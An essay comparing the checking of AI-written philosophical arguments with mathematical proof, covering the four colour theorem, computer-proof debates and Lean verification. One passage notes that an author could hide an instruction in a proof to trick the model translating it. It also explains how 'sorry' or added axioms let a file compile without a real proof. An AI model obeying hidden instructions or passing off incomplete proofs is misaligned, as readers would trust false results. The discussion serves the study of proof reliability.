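# Judging AI-written philosophical arguments by the standards of mathematical proof

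## What it means to check an argument

Mathematicians and philosophers both argue by trying to show that one statement follows from others. Mathematicians agree about nearly everything they have proved, but philosophers still disagree about most of the questions they consider central, including free will and the basis of morality. One common explanation is that readers can check a mathematical proof step by step but have nothing so definite to check in a philosophical argument.

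Language models now write both mathematical proofs and philosophical arguments. These programs learn from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, and their developers then train them further to answer questions and carry out tasks. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that a mathematician working with the model Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that software confirmed every step. Language models also write fluent philosophy. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog rates their answers above those of most undergraduates and below those of doctoral students, and thinks the main obstacle is that answers to philosophical questions are "generally unverifiable".

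### Premises, validity and soundness

A premise is a claim that an argument starts from and does not itself prove. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an example with two false premises: every toaster is made of gold, and everything made of gold is a time-travel device. The conclusion is that every toaster is a time-travel device. The argument is still valid, which in logic means only that the conclusion must be true if the premises are.

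Logicians usually test validity by looking at an argument's form. When letters replace the content words, the toaster argument becomes "every A is B, every B is C, so every A is C." It is valid because no choice of A, B and C makes the premises true and the conclusion false. By contrast, "all popes live in the Vatican, John Paul II lives in the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope" is invalid, even though every statement in it was true during his papacy. The same form also gives "all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, so the Earth is a basketball," which has true premises and a false conclusion.

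An argument is sound if it is valid and has only true premises. The encyclopedia's example of a sound argument contains a small mistake. It says that all tigers are mammals and no mammals have scales, so no tigers have scales. The argument is valid and its conclusion is true, but pangolins are mammals with scales, so the second premise is false and the argument is unsound. Replacing "scales" with "gills" would make it sound. Logic alone can't reveal the mistake, because finding it requires knowing about pangolins.

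Arguments in ordinary prose also tend to leave premises out. As written, "My table is circular, so it is not square" has the form "x is F, so x is not G", which is invalid. Some logicians hold that the speaker is relying on the unstated premise that nothing is both circular and square. Adding that premise makes the argument valid. Anyone checking a philosophical essay has to fill in many such premises before they can assess the form of its arguments.

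### Informal and formal proofs

An axiom is a statement that a mathematical system accepts without proof. It is like a premise, except that everyone who works in the system has agreed to it in advance. *Formal Proof* (Hales, 2008) describes HOL Light, proof-checking software that needs only three axioms. One is that two functions are the same if they give the same output for every input.

A rule of inference is a fixed pattern that allows a step from some statements to another. HOL Light has ten such rules, one of which allows the step from "a = b" and "b = c" to "a = c". A much older rule, modus ponens, allows the step from "p" and "if p then q" to "q".

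An informal proof is written in ordinary mathematical prose and is meant to convince experts. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is even because each has one left over after pairing, and the two leftovers make a pair. A formal proof is written in a precise artificial language and spells out so much that every step is an instance of a stated rule. Harrison (2008) points out that the designers of such languages usually make sure a purely mechanical process can verify the proofs.

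Hales gives the example of 1 + 1 = 2. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Addition obeys two rules: a + 0 = a, and a + S(b) = S(a + b). Then

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2,

and each equals sign has a definition or a rule behind it.

Almost nobody writes mathematics this way by hand, because the proofs become too long. Bourbaki, a group of mathematicians, tried to rebuild the subject from its foundations. Hales cites a calculation that writing out the definition of the number 1 in their system's most basic symbols would take more than four trillion symbols. So mathematicians skip the routine steps and trust their readers to supply them, but sometimes a gap hides an unproved assumption. In the first proposition of the *Elements*, Euclid constructs a triangle with equal sides by drawing two circles, each through the other's centre, and using a point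 where they cross. His axioms do not guarantee that the circles cross, so his proof has the same kind of gap as the circular table example.

### Two short arguments

This vocabulary makes it possible to compare a short proof with a short piece of philosophy. The proof shows that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means "twice some whole number".

1. Let a and b be even. Then there are whole numbers m and n such that a = 2m and b = 2n.
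2. So a + b = 2m + 2n.
3. By the distributive law, 2m + 2n = 2(m + n).
4. Since m and n are whole numbers, m + n is a whole number too.
5. So a + b is twice a whole number, which is what "even" means.

The proof that two even numbers have an even sum works by factoring out the 2. For 6 and 10, this gives 2 × 3 + 2 × 5 = 2 × 8. Its premises are the definition of "even", the distributive law and the fact that whole numbers add up to whole numbers. A reader who doubts the distributive law can look up a proof of it from simpler axioms.

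In 1954 the logician Martin Davis programmed a vacuum-tube machine in Princeton with a procedure that can decide the truth of any statement about the addition of whole numbers. The procedure is extremely slow. In *The Early History of Automated Deduction* (2001), Davis recalls that the program's "great triumph" was to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. Hales dates the era of computer proof from that result.

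The philosophical argument concerns what people can know about the world around them. *Closure on Skepticism* (Roush, 2010) describes the scenario behind it, in which a brain floats in fluid and a supercomputer uses electrodes to feed it impressions of a world exactly like this one. The idea descends from René Descartes, who imagined an evil demon deceiving him about everything (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Brain in a Vat Argument*). A sceptic, here someone who denies that we have knowledge of the external world, can then argue as follows.

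1. If I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat, then I cannot know that I have hands.
2. I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat.
3. So I cannot know that I have hands.

The first line has some appeal because a bodiless brain has no hands, so if you know you have hands, you would seem to know that you are not a brain in a vat. The second has some appeal because everything would look and feel the same if you were in the vat.

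A reader can confirm that the argument is valid by checking four cases. The speaker either can or cannot know that she is not a brain in a vat, and either can or cannot know that she has hands. Line 1 excludes the case where she cannot know that she is not a brain in a vat but can know that she has hands. Line 2 excludes the two cases where she can know that she is not a brain in a vat. In the remaining case she can know neither, so line 3 is true. The step is modus ponens, with "I cannot know that I am not a brain in a vat" in the place of p.

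So the sceptic's argument is as good in form as the proof about even numbers. But while people who follow the proof believe its conclusion, most people who follow the sceptic's argument still believe that they know they have hands, and look for a premise to reject. Black (2002), in *A Moorean Response to Brain-in-a-Vat Skepticism*, describes three responses to a close relative of the argument. One can accept the conclusion. One can insist, in the style of the philosopher G. E. Moore, that one does know that one has hands, and infer that one also knows that one is not a brain in a vat. Or one can hold that the standards for knowledge are higher in some conversations than in others, so that the sceptic is right in some and Moore in others. None of these responses involves rejecting the reasoning from premises to conclusion.

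The response in Moore's style even keeps line 1, and uses it to reason backwards. A reader of any valid argument can do this, because validity rules out only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion. The reader can therefore either accept the conclusion or reject a premise. In principle a reader could treat the proof about even numbers the same way, but nobody is more confident that two even numbers can have an odd sum than that the distributive law holds.

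### Four meanings of "the standard of proof"

Asking philosophy to meet the standard of mathematical proof could mean asking for any of four things: that the steps follow, that readers accept the premises, that the verdict on an argument does not depend on who wrote it, or that competent readers end up agreeing. The sceptic's argument meets some of these standards but not others. The same may well be true of a philosophical essay by a language model, so the essay needs a separate test for each.

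An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises. Checking validity is the part of checking an argument that comes closest to being mechanical, once someone has extracted the argument's logical form. Extracting the form can be hard, because sentences with the same grammar can have different implications. "Tony is a ferocious tiger" implies that Tony is a tiger, but "Clinton is a lame duck" does not imply that Clinton is a duck. Validity is also easy to achieve. Every statement follows from itself, so there is a valid argument for every thesis in philosophy and another for its denial. A model could therefore produce only valid arguments and still give no good reason to believe their conclusions.

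The two short arguments differ in whether readers accept their starting points. A sound argument needs premises that are true, not just accepted, but a reader has only her own judgement and evidence for deciding which premises are true. A mathematician who doubts an axiom can still agree that a theorem follows from it, and for many purposes that is all the theorem's author wanted. The sceptic wants to establish the conclusion itself, that nobody can know that they have hands. Most philosophers would readily grant the much less alarming claim that this conclusion holds if the premises are true. Philosophers do defend their premises, but with further arguments that have premises of their own. Often the chain stops at an intuition, a judgement about a case or a principle that seems true although nobody has derived it from anything else.

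Independence from the author is less obvious, and a puzzle about prime numbers explains it most clearly. A widely used test for whether a large number is prime picks smaller numbers at random and does a quick calculation with each. A prime number always passes, but a number that is not prime fails for at least three quarters of the possible picks. The probability that such a number passes k random picks is therefore at most 1/4ᵏ, which is less than one in a million for ten picks. Mathematicians do not count passing this test as a proof that a number is prime, even though the chance of a mistake in some very long published proofs is surely greater than that.

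Easwaran (2009), in *Probabilistic Proofs and Transferability*, offers an explanation. The person who ran the test knows that she picked her ten numbers at random. A reader does not know this, since the author could have searched for ten that raise no flag. The reader has to trust the author, so the argument is not transferable. A proof is transferable if considering its steps alone would convince a suitable expert. The test does give a transferable proof when a pick raises a flag, because a single flag shows that the tested number is not prime, and anybody can redo the calculation. In practice mathematicians take a lot on trust, especially outside their own specialism, but Easwaran claims that when every published proof is transferable, there is no particular step that a competent reader must take on trust.

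This property makes the identity of a proof's author irrelevant, and Easwaran thinks some philosophy has it too. The example is a 1963 paper in which Edmund Gettier described cases of people who have a justified true belief but do not seem to have knowledge. A reader who shares the intuition about these cases need not trust Gettier, and for such a reader Easwaran calls the argument "just as transferable as any mathematical argument". Likewise, the sceptic's argument is transferable to anyone who already finds lines 1 and 2 compelling, whether Descartes or a chatbot wrote them. But the text offers no further reason to accept the conclusion to a reader who does not share the intuition. Much philosophical writing is also not transferable in this way. If an argument relies on an experiment that recorded what hundreds of people said about Gettier's cases, for example, the reader has to trust whoever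 ran the experiment.

Agreement among competent readers is a fact about a community, and it takes time to appear. The philosopher David Chalmers uses it to compare disciplines in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014). Of the 23 mathematical problems David Hilbert posed in 1900, Chalmers counts about ten as clearly solved, with universal consensus, and seven as partly solved. None of the problems in Bertrand Russell's *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912) has led to universal agreement, and almost none has come close. Chalmers also cites a 2009 survey sent to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments, of whom 47% replied. On 23 of its 30 questions, the most popular answer had less than 60% support.

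A whole field can agree on something false, so Chalmers measures progress by convergence on the truth, not by agreement alone. Agreement can also be shallower than it looks. The survey's most lopsided result was on the external world, where 82% of respondents favoured non-sceptical realism, roughly the view that the world is really there and that people can know about it, and only 5% favoured scepticism. So philosophers are about as united as they ever get in thinking that the brain-in-a-vat argument has a false conclusion. But Chalmers calls the consensus somewhat misleading, because the bigger question is arguably how people know about the external world, and someone who cannot answer it will have trouble saying which of the sceptic's two premises is false.

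## The four colour theorem and the dispute over computer proof

Mathematicians can also take a long time to agree that somebody has proved something. A famous case is the four colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map whose countries are each in one piece, so that no two countries sharing a stretch of border have the same colour. Countries that touch only at a point may share a colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured this in 1852 while colouring the counties of England. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, of the University of Illinois, proved it in 1976 using about 1,200 hours of computer time, and nobody has yet found a proof that a person could check without a computer. Philosophers soon began debating what sort of knowledge such a proof gives, and many of their points have recurred in debates about proofs by AI.

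### Kempe's proof and its mistake

The barrister Alfred Kempe published a proof of the theorem in 1879 that was accepted at first but turned out to be wrong. Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, traces how the successful proof of 1976 came to use several of Kempe's ideas.

Kempe supposed that the theorem was false. Then some maps need five colours, and one of them has the fewest countries. This is the smallest counterexample, and four colours are enough for every map with fewer countries than it has. Kempe tried to show that no such map can exist. It is enough to consider maps in which exactly three countries meet at each corner, counting the surrounding sea as a country. Write F for the number of countries, E for the number of borders and V for the number of corners. Euler's formula for maps is F + V = E + 2. Three borders end at each corner and each border has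 two ends, so 3V = 2E, and putting this into Euler's formula gives

6F − 2E = 12.

Each border belongs to two countries, so adding up every country's number of borders also gives 2E. If a country with k borders has a score of 6 − k, the scores of all the countries therefore add up to 12. Only countries with five or fewer borders have a positive score, so every map contains at least one such country.

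Shrinking such a country to a point leaves a map with fewer countries, so four colours are enough to colour it. The country can then be restored and coloured if its neighbours leave one of the four colours free. If it has only two or three neighbours, they always do. Suppose it has four, coloured red, blue, green and yellow in order around it, and consider every path from the red neighbour that runs only through red and green countries. If no such path reaches the green neighbour, swapping red and green in all the countries on these paths turns the red neighbour green without creating a clash, which frees red. If a path does reach the green neighbour, it closes a loop that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping blue and yellow on one side of the loop frees a colour instead.

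When a country had five neighbours, Kempe sometimes made two swaps at once. Suppose the neighbours are red, green, red, blue and yellow, in order. Kempe used one swap to turn one red neighbour yellow and another to turn the other red neighbour blue, which seems to free red for the country in the middle. Either swap is harmless alone. But the first also turns some yellow countries elsewhere on the map red, and the second turns some blue ones red, so two countries that share a border may both end up red.

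In 1890 Percy Heawood pointed out an error in Alfred Kempe's proof of the four colour theorem. Mathematicians had accepted the proof for eleven years, as Sipka recounts in *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*. It used no machine and was short enough for any specialist to read through, but its readers still missed the error. Peter Guthrie Tait's proof of the same theorem appeared in 1880, and its gap was found in 1891, according to Thomas's *An update on the Four-Color Theorem*.

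### How the 1976 proof works

Heawood rescued enough of Kempe's argument to prove that five colours always suffice. For four colours, the country with five borders (the pentagon) remained the obstacle, and later mathematicians tried to replace it with larger groups of neighbouring countries, which they called configurations. They needed a list of configurations with two properties. The list had to be unavoidable, meaning that every map that might be a smallest counterexample contains at least one configuration from it. And each configuration had to be reducible, meaning that a four-colouring of the rest of the map always extends to the configuration, if necessary after some changes such as Kempe's swaps. The proof then has this form:

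1. If the theorem is false, there is a smallest counterexample.
2. A smallest counterexample must contain a configuration from the list, because the list is unavoidable.
3. A smallest counterexample cannot contain a configuration from the list, because each one is reducible.
4. So the theorem is true.

Anyone can see that the argument is valid. The labour lies in finding a list for which lines 2 and 3 both hold.

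To show that a list is unavoidable, Appel and Haken used discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch had invented. Wilson illustrates it with a result from 1904: if no country on a map has fewer than five borders, then somewhere a pentagon touches another pentagon or a hexagon. Suppose this never happens. Each country with k borders gets a charge of 6 − k, so the total is 12, as before. Pentagons start with a charge of 1, hexagons with 0, and larger countries with negative charges. Each pentagon then sends one fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, which by assumption all have at least seven borders. The pentagons drop to 0. A country with seven borders starts at −1, so it would need at least six pentagons around it to become positive, and two of those would touch. Larger countries are even further from becoming positive. So no country has a positive charge, but the total is still 12,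 which is a contradiction.

Appel and Haken's own discharging procedure had 487 rules. They carried it out by hand, going through about 10,000 neighbourhoods of countries.

The proof depends on a computer to check reducibility. In 1913 George Birkhoff had shown by hand that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. Six countries surround the diamond, and there are 31 ways to colour that ring, apart from changes in the names of the colours. Sixteen of them extend directly to the diamond, and the other fifteen do so after suitable swaps. But the number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring, to 2,461 for ten countries and 199,291 for fourteen. Small rings were not enough, because Edward Moore had constructed a map showing that any such list must include a configuration with a ring of at least twelve. Appel and Haken estimated that one person working forty-hour weeks would need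 about five years to check the computer's output for one of the harder configurations by hand.

Appel and Haken, with the graduate student John Koch, programmed the test for reducibility and ran it on each configuration. If a configuration had not passed after ninety minutes on one machine, or thirty on a faster one, they dropped it and changed the discharging rules to get a replacement. They had earlier used computers to explore possible lists of configurations, and recalled that the program's strategies were often "far more clever than those we would have tried". The finished proof relies only on the final list, the discharging argument and the reducibility tests, not on those strategies.

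Published accounts give different sizes for the list of configurations, partly because Appel and Haken kept shortening it. According to Wilson, the July 1976 preprint had 1,936. The 1977 published version had 1,482, after Appel and Haken removed repeats and configurations that contained smaller ones, and they later reduced the number to 1,405. Thomas gives 1,476. The abstract of the 1977 paper on reducibility, which Celebratio Mathematica reprints, gives the maximum ring size, fourteen, but no total. The best figure for the proof as published is therefore 1,482.

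### What the later proofs repaired

When Haken explained the proof to a meeting in Toronto in August 1976, an observer who had expected an ovation heard polite applause. Many in the audience disliked depending on a computer and suspected an error somewhere in the printouts. Yet the part that people had done by hand was at least as hard to trust. Appel's daughter Laurel spent a month on its 700 pages and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but fifty at once, and repairing the rest took five days. Haken found this reassuring, since a faulty configuration was easy to replace and no single one could invalidate the whole proof. Outsiders had less evidence that the proof was sound. Ulrich Schmidt, a student, made the most thorough independent check that Thomas knew of, and he got through only about 40% of the discharging part in a year. He found one real mistake, which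 took Haken two weeks to fix.

In *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997), Robertson, Sanders and colleagues gave two reasons why doubts about the original proof had persisted. A computer had done part of it, which they thought might be "a necessary evil". And as far as they knew, nobody had independently checked all of the part meant for human readers, which they found "more disturbing". They tried to read the original proof, gave up, and spent a year making their own, which has the same structure but uses 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules. They also wrote the unavoidability argument in a formal language, so that a computer could check it in minutes. A person can verify each of its roughly 13,000 lines, though Thomas, one of the four, admits that they lacked the persistence to verify them all. Two of Thomas's students and a third student elsewhere then checked the computer work, partly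 with programs they had written themselves.

That removed most of the worry about the hand-checked part and much of the worry about an unnoticed error in one program. Thomas acknowledges that the team still had not proved that their compiler translated the programs correctly or that the hardware never failed, but thinks a machine fault that recurs identically on every computer and every compiler is far less likely than a human error in checking the same number of cases.

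Another worry about the method was that some configurations pass the test only after being replaced with something smaller, and careless replacement can produce a country that borders itself. Steinberger (2009), in *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations*, found a list that does not need this replacement, but it has more and larger cases. The sizes of the three proofs, from Wilson and from Steinberger's own count, are as follows.

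| Proof | Configurations | Discharging rules | Largest ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and Haken | 1,482 | 487 | 14 |
| Robertson and colleagues | 633 | 32 | 14 |
| Steinberger | 2,822 | 42 | 16 |

The remaining question was whether the programs computed what the mathematics required. In 2004 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, based on the approach of Robertson and colleagues. *The Four Colour Theorem* (Gonthier, 2008) describes how he rebuilt even the geometry in combinatorial terms, so that no step depends on a picture. The proof covers both the calculations and the argument that they establish the theorem. Coq checks both against the rules of logic, so people need to review only the statement of the theorem. Gonthier puts the share that needs no human review at 99.8%. A reader must still trust Coq and the machine it runs on, but no longer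 has to trust any program written specially for this theorem.

### Tymoczko's argument and the replies

In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the 1976 proof had changed what mathematical knowledge is. Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, and Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, both set out the argument, and between them they supply these steps:

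1. A traditional proof is surveyable: a mathematician can go through it, grasp it and verify it as a whole.
2. Nobody has surveyed a proof of the four colour theorem, and probably nobody ever will.
3. A computer run fills the gap, and whoever accepts its result relies on the premise that carefully written programs reliably give true outputs.
4. That premise is about a piece of equipment, and only experience can support it.
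5. So our knowledge of the theorem is empirical. It rests partly on experiment, whereas a traditional proof gives a priori knowledge, which rests on reasoning alone.

Tanswell and Berg are not wholly convinced by line 2. They remark that checking 1,482 configurations may not exceed human patience, given that the mobile game Candy Crush Saga has 17,495 levels. But if one hard configuration takes five years to check, the comparison does little to support their doubt.

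Line 1 is more vulnerable. Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it is not part of what makes something a proof. On his view, a proof too long to survey is still a proof, and a computer is a new means of checking it. Tymoczko could answer that the issue is our knowledge, and that an unchecked proof gives us none. Even so, surveyability is too strict a condition on mathematical knowledge as mathematicians ordinarily understand it. Tanswell and Berg cite the classification of finite simple groups, which combines results from thousands of pages by many authors. No individual can survey it, and the people involved believe it contains many small errors, but mathematicians broadly accept it.

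Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that ordinary proofs often contain calculations too, and that a reader who accepts such a proof relies on the empirical belief that somebody calculated correctly. Tanswell and Berg present this as an answer to Tymoczko, while Duede and Davey count the pair on Tymoczko's side. Both descriptions are fair, because Detlefsen and Luker agree that knowledge of the theorem is empirical but deny that this is new. The history of Kempe's proof supports them, since anyone who believed the theorem in 1885 because the experts had found no fault in his proof was relying on a fact about the experts.

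In a 1998 reply, Tyler Burge rejects line 3. In the middle of a long proof, a mathematician may remember having already proved a lemma and carry on. Burge argues that this does not make the theorem depend on a premise about how good the mathematician's memory is. If it did, mathematical papers would have to include such premises. He holds that people are entitled to trust memory when they reason, unless they have a reason to doubt it, and that the remembered reasoning supports the theorem. He says the same of the 1976 program. It carried out steps that Appel and Haken understood and could in principle have done themselves, so the program's reasoning supports the theorem. Reading a thermometer is different because it takes us beyond reasoning.

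One might object that thinkers already have memories, while somebody has to build and test a computer, and tests are experiments. Tanswell and Berg mention the faulty division in early Pentium processors, which a mathematician discovered when his prime-number calculations went wrong. Duede and Davey answer that tests show that a device can do our reasoning, but once it can, the tests are no more a premise of the proof than a memory test would be. This seems right, or at least hard to reject without accepting Detlefsen and Luker's conclusion for much of mathematics. If trusting a tested machine makes a result empirical, then trusting one's own notes or a colleague's calculation should do so too. On either view, the 1976 proof is in the same category as long human calculations, and neither view gives a special reason to doubt that the theorem is true.

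### The same dispute about AI

Burge's defence works only because Appel and Haken knew what their program was doing. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, but they are wrong to say that it checked that 1,834 graphs are four-colourable. Both the number and the task are incorrect. The program tested whether colourings of the ring around each configuration extend inwards. It didn't need to check that the configurations themselves were four-colourable, because they are small and Oystein Ore and Joel Stemple had already proved the theorem for all maps with up to 40 countries. The philosophical point still holds, since Appel and Haken understood the procedure that the program carried out.

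A trained neural network is not transparent in this way. Its developers understand how they trained it, but in general nobody can say what rule it follows to get from a question to an answer. Duede and Davey imagine a network that has sorted colourable from uncolourable graphs without error. If it then classifies a new set of graphs as colourable, its record is good evidence that they are, in the way that past success is evidence for a forecast. They compare the network to Burge's example of a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody else can follow. People might reasonably believe what the genius asserts, but Duede and Davey deny that this would give them mathematical knowledge.

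Duede and Davey's solution is to have the opaque machine produce a proof as well as an answer. Suppose a language model writes a formal proof that is too long for anyone to read, and a separate program checks it. The checker is transparent, because at any moment someone who understands it could say which step it is checking and against which rule. If the checker accepts the proof, they argue, we know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, regardless of how the model found the proof.

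Tanswell and Berg deny that proofs from language models can give properly mathematical justification. One of their arguments adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same results as addition until the total passes some enormous number, and different results after that. Every sum a model has done so far fits both "plus" and "quus", so we cannot tell from its record which pattern it has learned. It might even compute 2 + 2 correctly everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof. Greater reliability would not remove this possibility, and they conclude that trust in a model is at best like trust in a randomised test for prime numbers.

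Every sum a human has ever done also fits both patterns. Tanswell and Berg answer this objection by saying that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they rarely deviate in this way, whereas models are already known to behave strangely. This answer makes the argument depend on reliability after all. The strange behaviour they cite comes largely from GPT-4 and earlier models. If later models deviate as rarely as mathematicians do, only the logical possibility of "quus" remains, and that counts against human mathematicians as much as against models.

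Their other main argument is that checking a model's proof is harder than checking a person's. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur", meaning a worker who serves as backup for a machine that makes the decisions. Mathematicians who referee a paper often look at the overall strategy and the places where people tend to slip. They assume that the author wrote in good faith and got the routine parts right. A model may make a mistake in a routine line that no competent author would get wrong, and nothing in its fluent prose would alert the reader. If the model is nearly always right, staying alert becomes even harder. This argument is plausible, and unlike the "quus" argument, it gets stronger as models improve. But it is a claim about human attention, and Tanswell and Berg cite no experiment that compares how many errors readers catch in the two kinds of proof. Kempe's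 readers shared his training and could rely on his good faith, and they still did poorly at catching errors.

Duede and Davey would leave the checking to software, and Tanswell and Berg object to that as well. Models usually write informal proofs, which must be translated into a formal language, probably by another model. This task is known as autoformalisation. The software may then reject a proof only because it was badly translated, or accept one because the translation added an assumption or made the theorem trivial. An author might also hide an instruction in the text to trick the translating model. To rule out these problems, a person would have to inspect the formal proof, which would put them back in the role of the reverse centaur.

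The objection is strong when a model translates the theorem as well as its proof, because the checker may then approve a proof of a different theorem. It is much weaker when a person writes the formal statement and the model supplies only the proof. A model that had learned "quus" would then produce steps that the checker rejects, because the checker uses the definition of addition in the file, not the model's. A reader still has to examine the statement, its definitions and the axioms behind the proof, which can be demanding but is far less to check than the whole proof, as Gonthier's 99.8% suggests. Tanswell and Berg also say that approval by a checker is at best probabilistic, like the computer checking of the four colour theorem. Anyone who accepts Burge's account of that theorem will not see this as a defect.

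Duede and Davey have their own difficulty in saying to whom the checker must be transparent. Appel and Haken had designed their tests, but most mathematicians who rely on a proof assistant could not describe what it does at a given step. If it is enough that somebody could, these users have a priori knowledge. If each believer needs that understanding, many of them are instead trusting the checker for its record, as they would Burge's genius. Either way, they have excellent reason to believe the theorem. On that practical question, Duede and Davey have the stronger argument about formal proofs of statements that people have written or carefully read, while Tanswell and Berg's warnings apply to the informal proofs that models write in ordinary prose.

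### What philosophy can take from the case

The 1976 proof left many mathematicians dissatisfied even when they believed it. Ian Stewart complained that it made the theorem look like "a kind of monstrous coincidence" and did not explain why a suitable list should exist. Mathematicians can accept this because the theorem is worth having without an explanation. Philosophers often gain less from an unexplained result. If a machine merely confirmed that the brain-in-a-vat argument has a false conclusion, it would add little, because philosophers want to know which premise is at fault and why.

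The case is a better model for parts of philosophy where the criteria for success are already settled. Mathematicians had defined reducibility long before Appel and Haken ran their program, and rivals competing to find a proof all used the same tests. In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the theorem would follow if one configuration passed the simplest version of the test, which allows only colour swaps. Heesch recognised the configuration as one he had already listed as passing, and rumours of a proof spread. Shimamoto asked for a recheck, and after the computer had run for twenty-six hours, the configuration failed. The proof therefore failed too, and nobody suggested that the configuration might be reducible in some deeper sense.

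Some philosophical work has a test like that. Checking the validity of the sceptic's argument took four cases, and if it had taken four million, a philosopher could have given them to a computer for the same reasons that Appel and Haken did. But neither the sceptic nor the follower of Moore could write a program to test the premise that nobody can know that they are not a brain in a vat, because they have not agreed on what result would count as passing or failing.

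## How a proof assistant checks an AI's proof, and what it leaves to people

Appel and Haken's program tested one property of one kind of configuration, whereas a proof assistant can check a proof on any mathematical subject by testing whether each step follows a stated rule. The proof assistant that mathematicians use most is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while working at Microsoft. Its users have built a shared library called Mathlib, and a new proof can cite anything in it. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the library's size at nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

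### What the kernel checks

A Lean file states a theorem and then gives a proof. The example below proves that if A and B are both true, then B and A are both true. It follows an example in the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, with different letters.

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A := by
  intro h
  apply And.intro
  · exact h.right
  · exact h.left
```

The first line names the theorem and lets A and B stand for any two statements ("Prop", short for proposition, is Lean's word for a statement). The claim comes next, where ∧ means "and" and → means "if … then". The symbols ":= by" mark the start of the proof.

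The second line introduces h, an assumed proof of A ∧ B, which leaves B ∧ A to prove. The third line splits that goal into two, B and then A, using the rule that one proves an "and" by proving each half. The right half of h proves B, and the left half proves A.

These lines are really instructions. Lean follows them to build a proof object, which in this case is a function:

```
fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
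```

In Lean, a proof that A ∧ B implies B ∧ A can be written as a function that takes a proof of A ∧ B and returns a proof of B paired with a proof of A. This works because Lean treats every statement as a type, or kind of thing, and every proof of the statement as a thing of that type. *The Math Is Haunted* explains that even 2 = 2 is a type, which surprises programmers, who expect it to be simply true or false.

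The kernel is the small part of Lean that checks whether the object has the type the theorem requires. Since h has type A ∧ B, h.right has type B and h.left has type A. So the pair has type B ∧ A, and the kernel accepts the proof. Swapping the last two lines would put a proof of A where a proof of B is required, and Lean would reject the proof. The kernel examines only the object, so it doesn't matter whether a person, a language model or one of Lean's own search procedures wrote the instructions.

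A file can compile, meaning that Lean processes it without errors, and still not contain a full proof. Authors who want to put off part of a proof write "sorry" in its place. Lean gives a warning but no error, so even a file claiming to prove 2 = 3 would compile this way. A file can also declare new axioms, which lets an author assume the theorem itself instead of proving it.

Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, including a special one for any leftover "sorry". Ordinary mathematics needs only three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other. The second lets mathematicians pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third allows related objects to count as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number. In the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of a forum for Lean users, Jason Rute does not rule out further axioms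 but warns that each one makes a proof "twice as hard to trust".

### Why length matters

Suppose that a proof has 1,000 steps and that each is right with probability 99.9%. The probability that they are all right is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

The proof is more likely than not to contain a mistake, even though any particular step is almost certainly correct. To have a 99% chance that the whole proof is right, each step would need to be about 99.999% reliable. This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent, which is not quite true, since an author who misunderstands a definition will probably misuse it more than once. It also counts mistakes that are easy to repair. But it explains why a reader should trust a long chain of steps much less than any one of them.

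A kernel removes the author's reliability from this calculation. A model can get most of its attempts wrong and still produce a correct proof, as long as Lean rejects the bad attempts and the model keeps trying. The main remaining risks are a bug in the kernel and a formal statement that does not mean what people think it means, neither of which recurs at every step. A longer search gives a model more chances to hit a bug, but this risk should grow far more slowly than the risk of an ordinary mistake.

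Models have also made formal proofs much faster to produce. Hales, who led the effort to prove the Kepler conjecture about the densest way to pack spheres, estimates that its formal proof took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its models had generated in 11 days. Very few people will read any of those lines, so it is important to know what Lean's acceptance of them establishes.

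### Buzzard's four questions

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, took this up in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Xena. He proposes four questions to ask about Lean code before believing the theorem, especially when an AI wrote the code:

1. Does the formal statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove that statement?
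4. Does it exploit a bug in the kernel?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He writes a version in Lean that lets a, b and c be any natural numbers. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The statement still compiles, because Lean only requires a statement to make sense. A proof of it would not compile, so anyone who tried to prove it would find out that something was wrong. A slip that makes a theorem easier to prove than intended is more dangerous, because the proof may compile.

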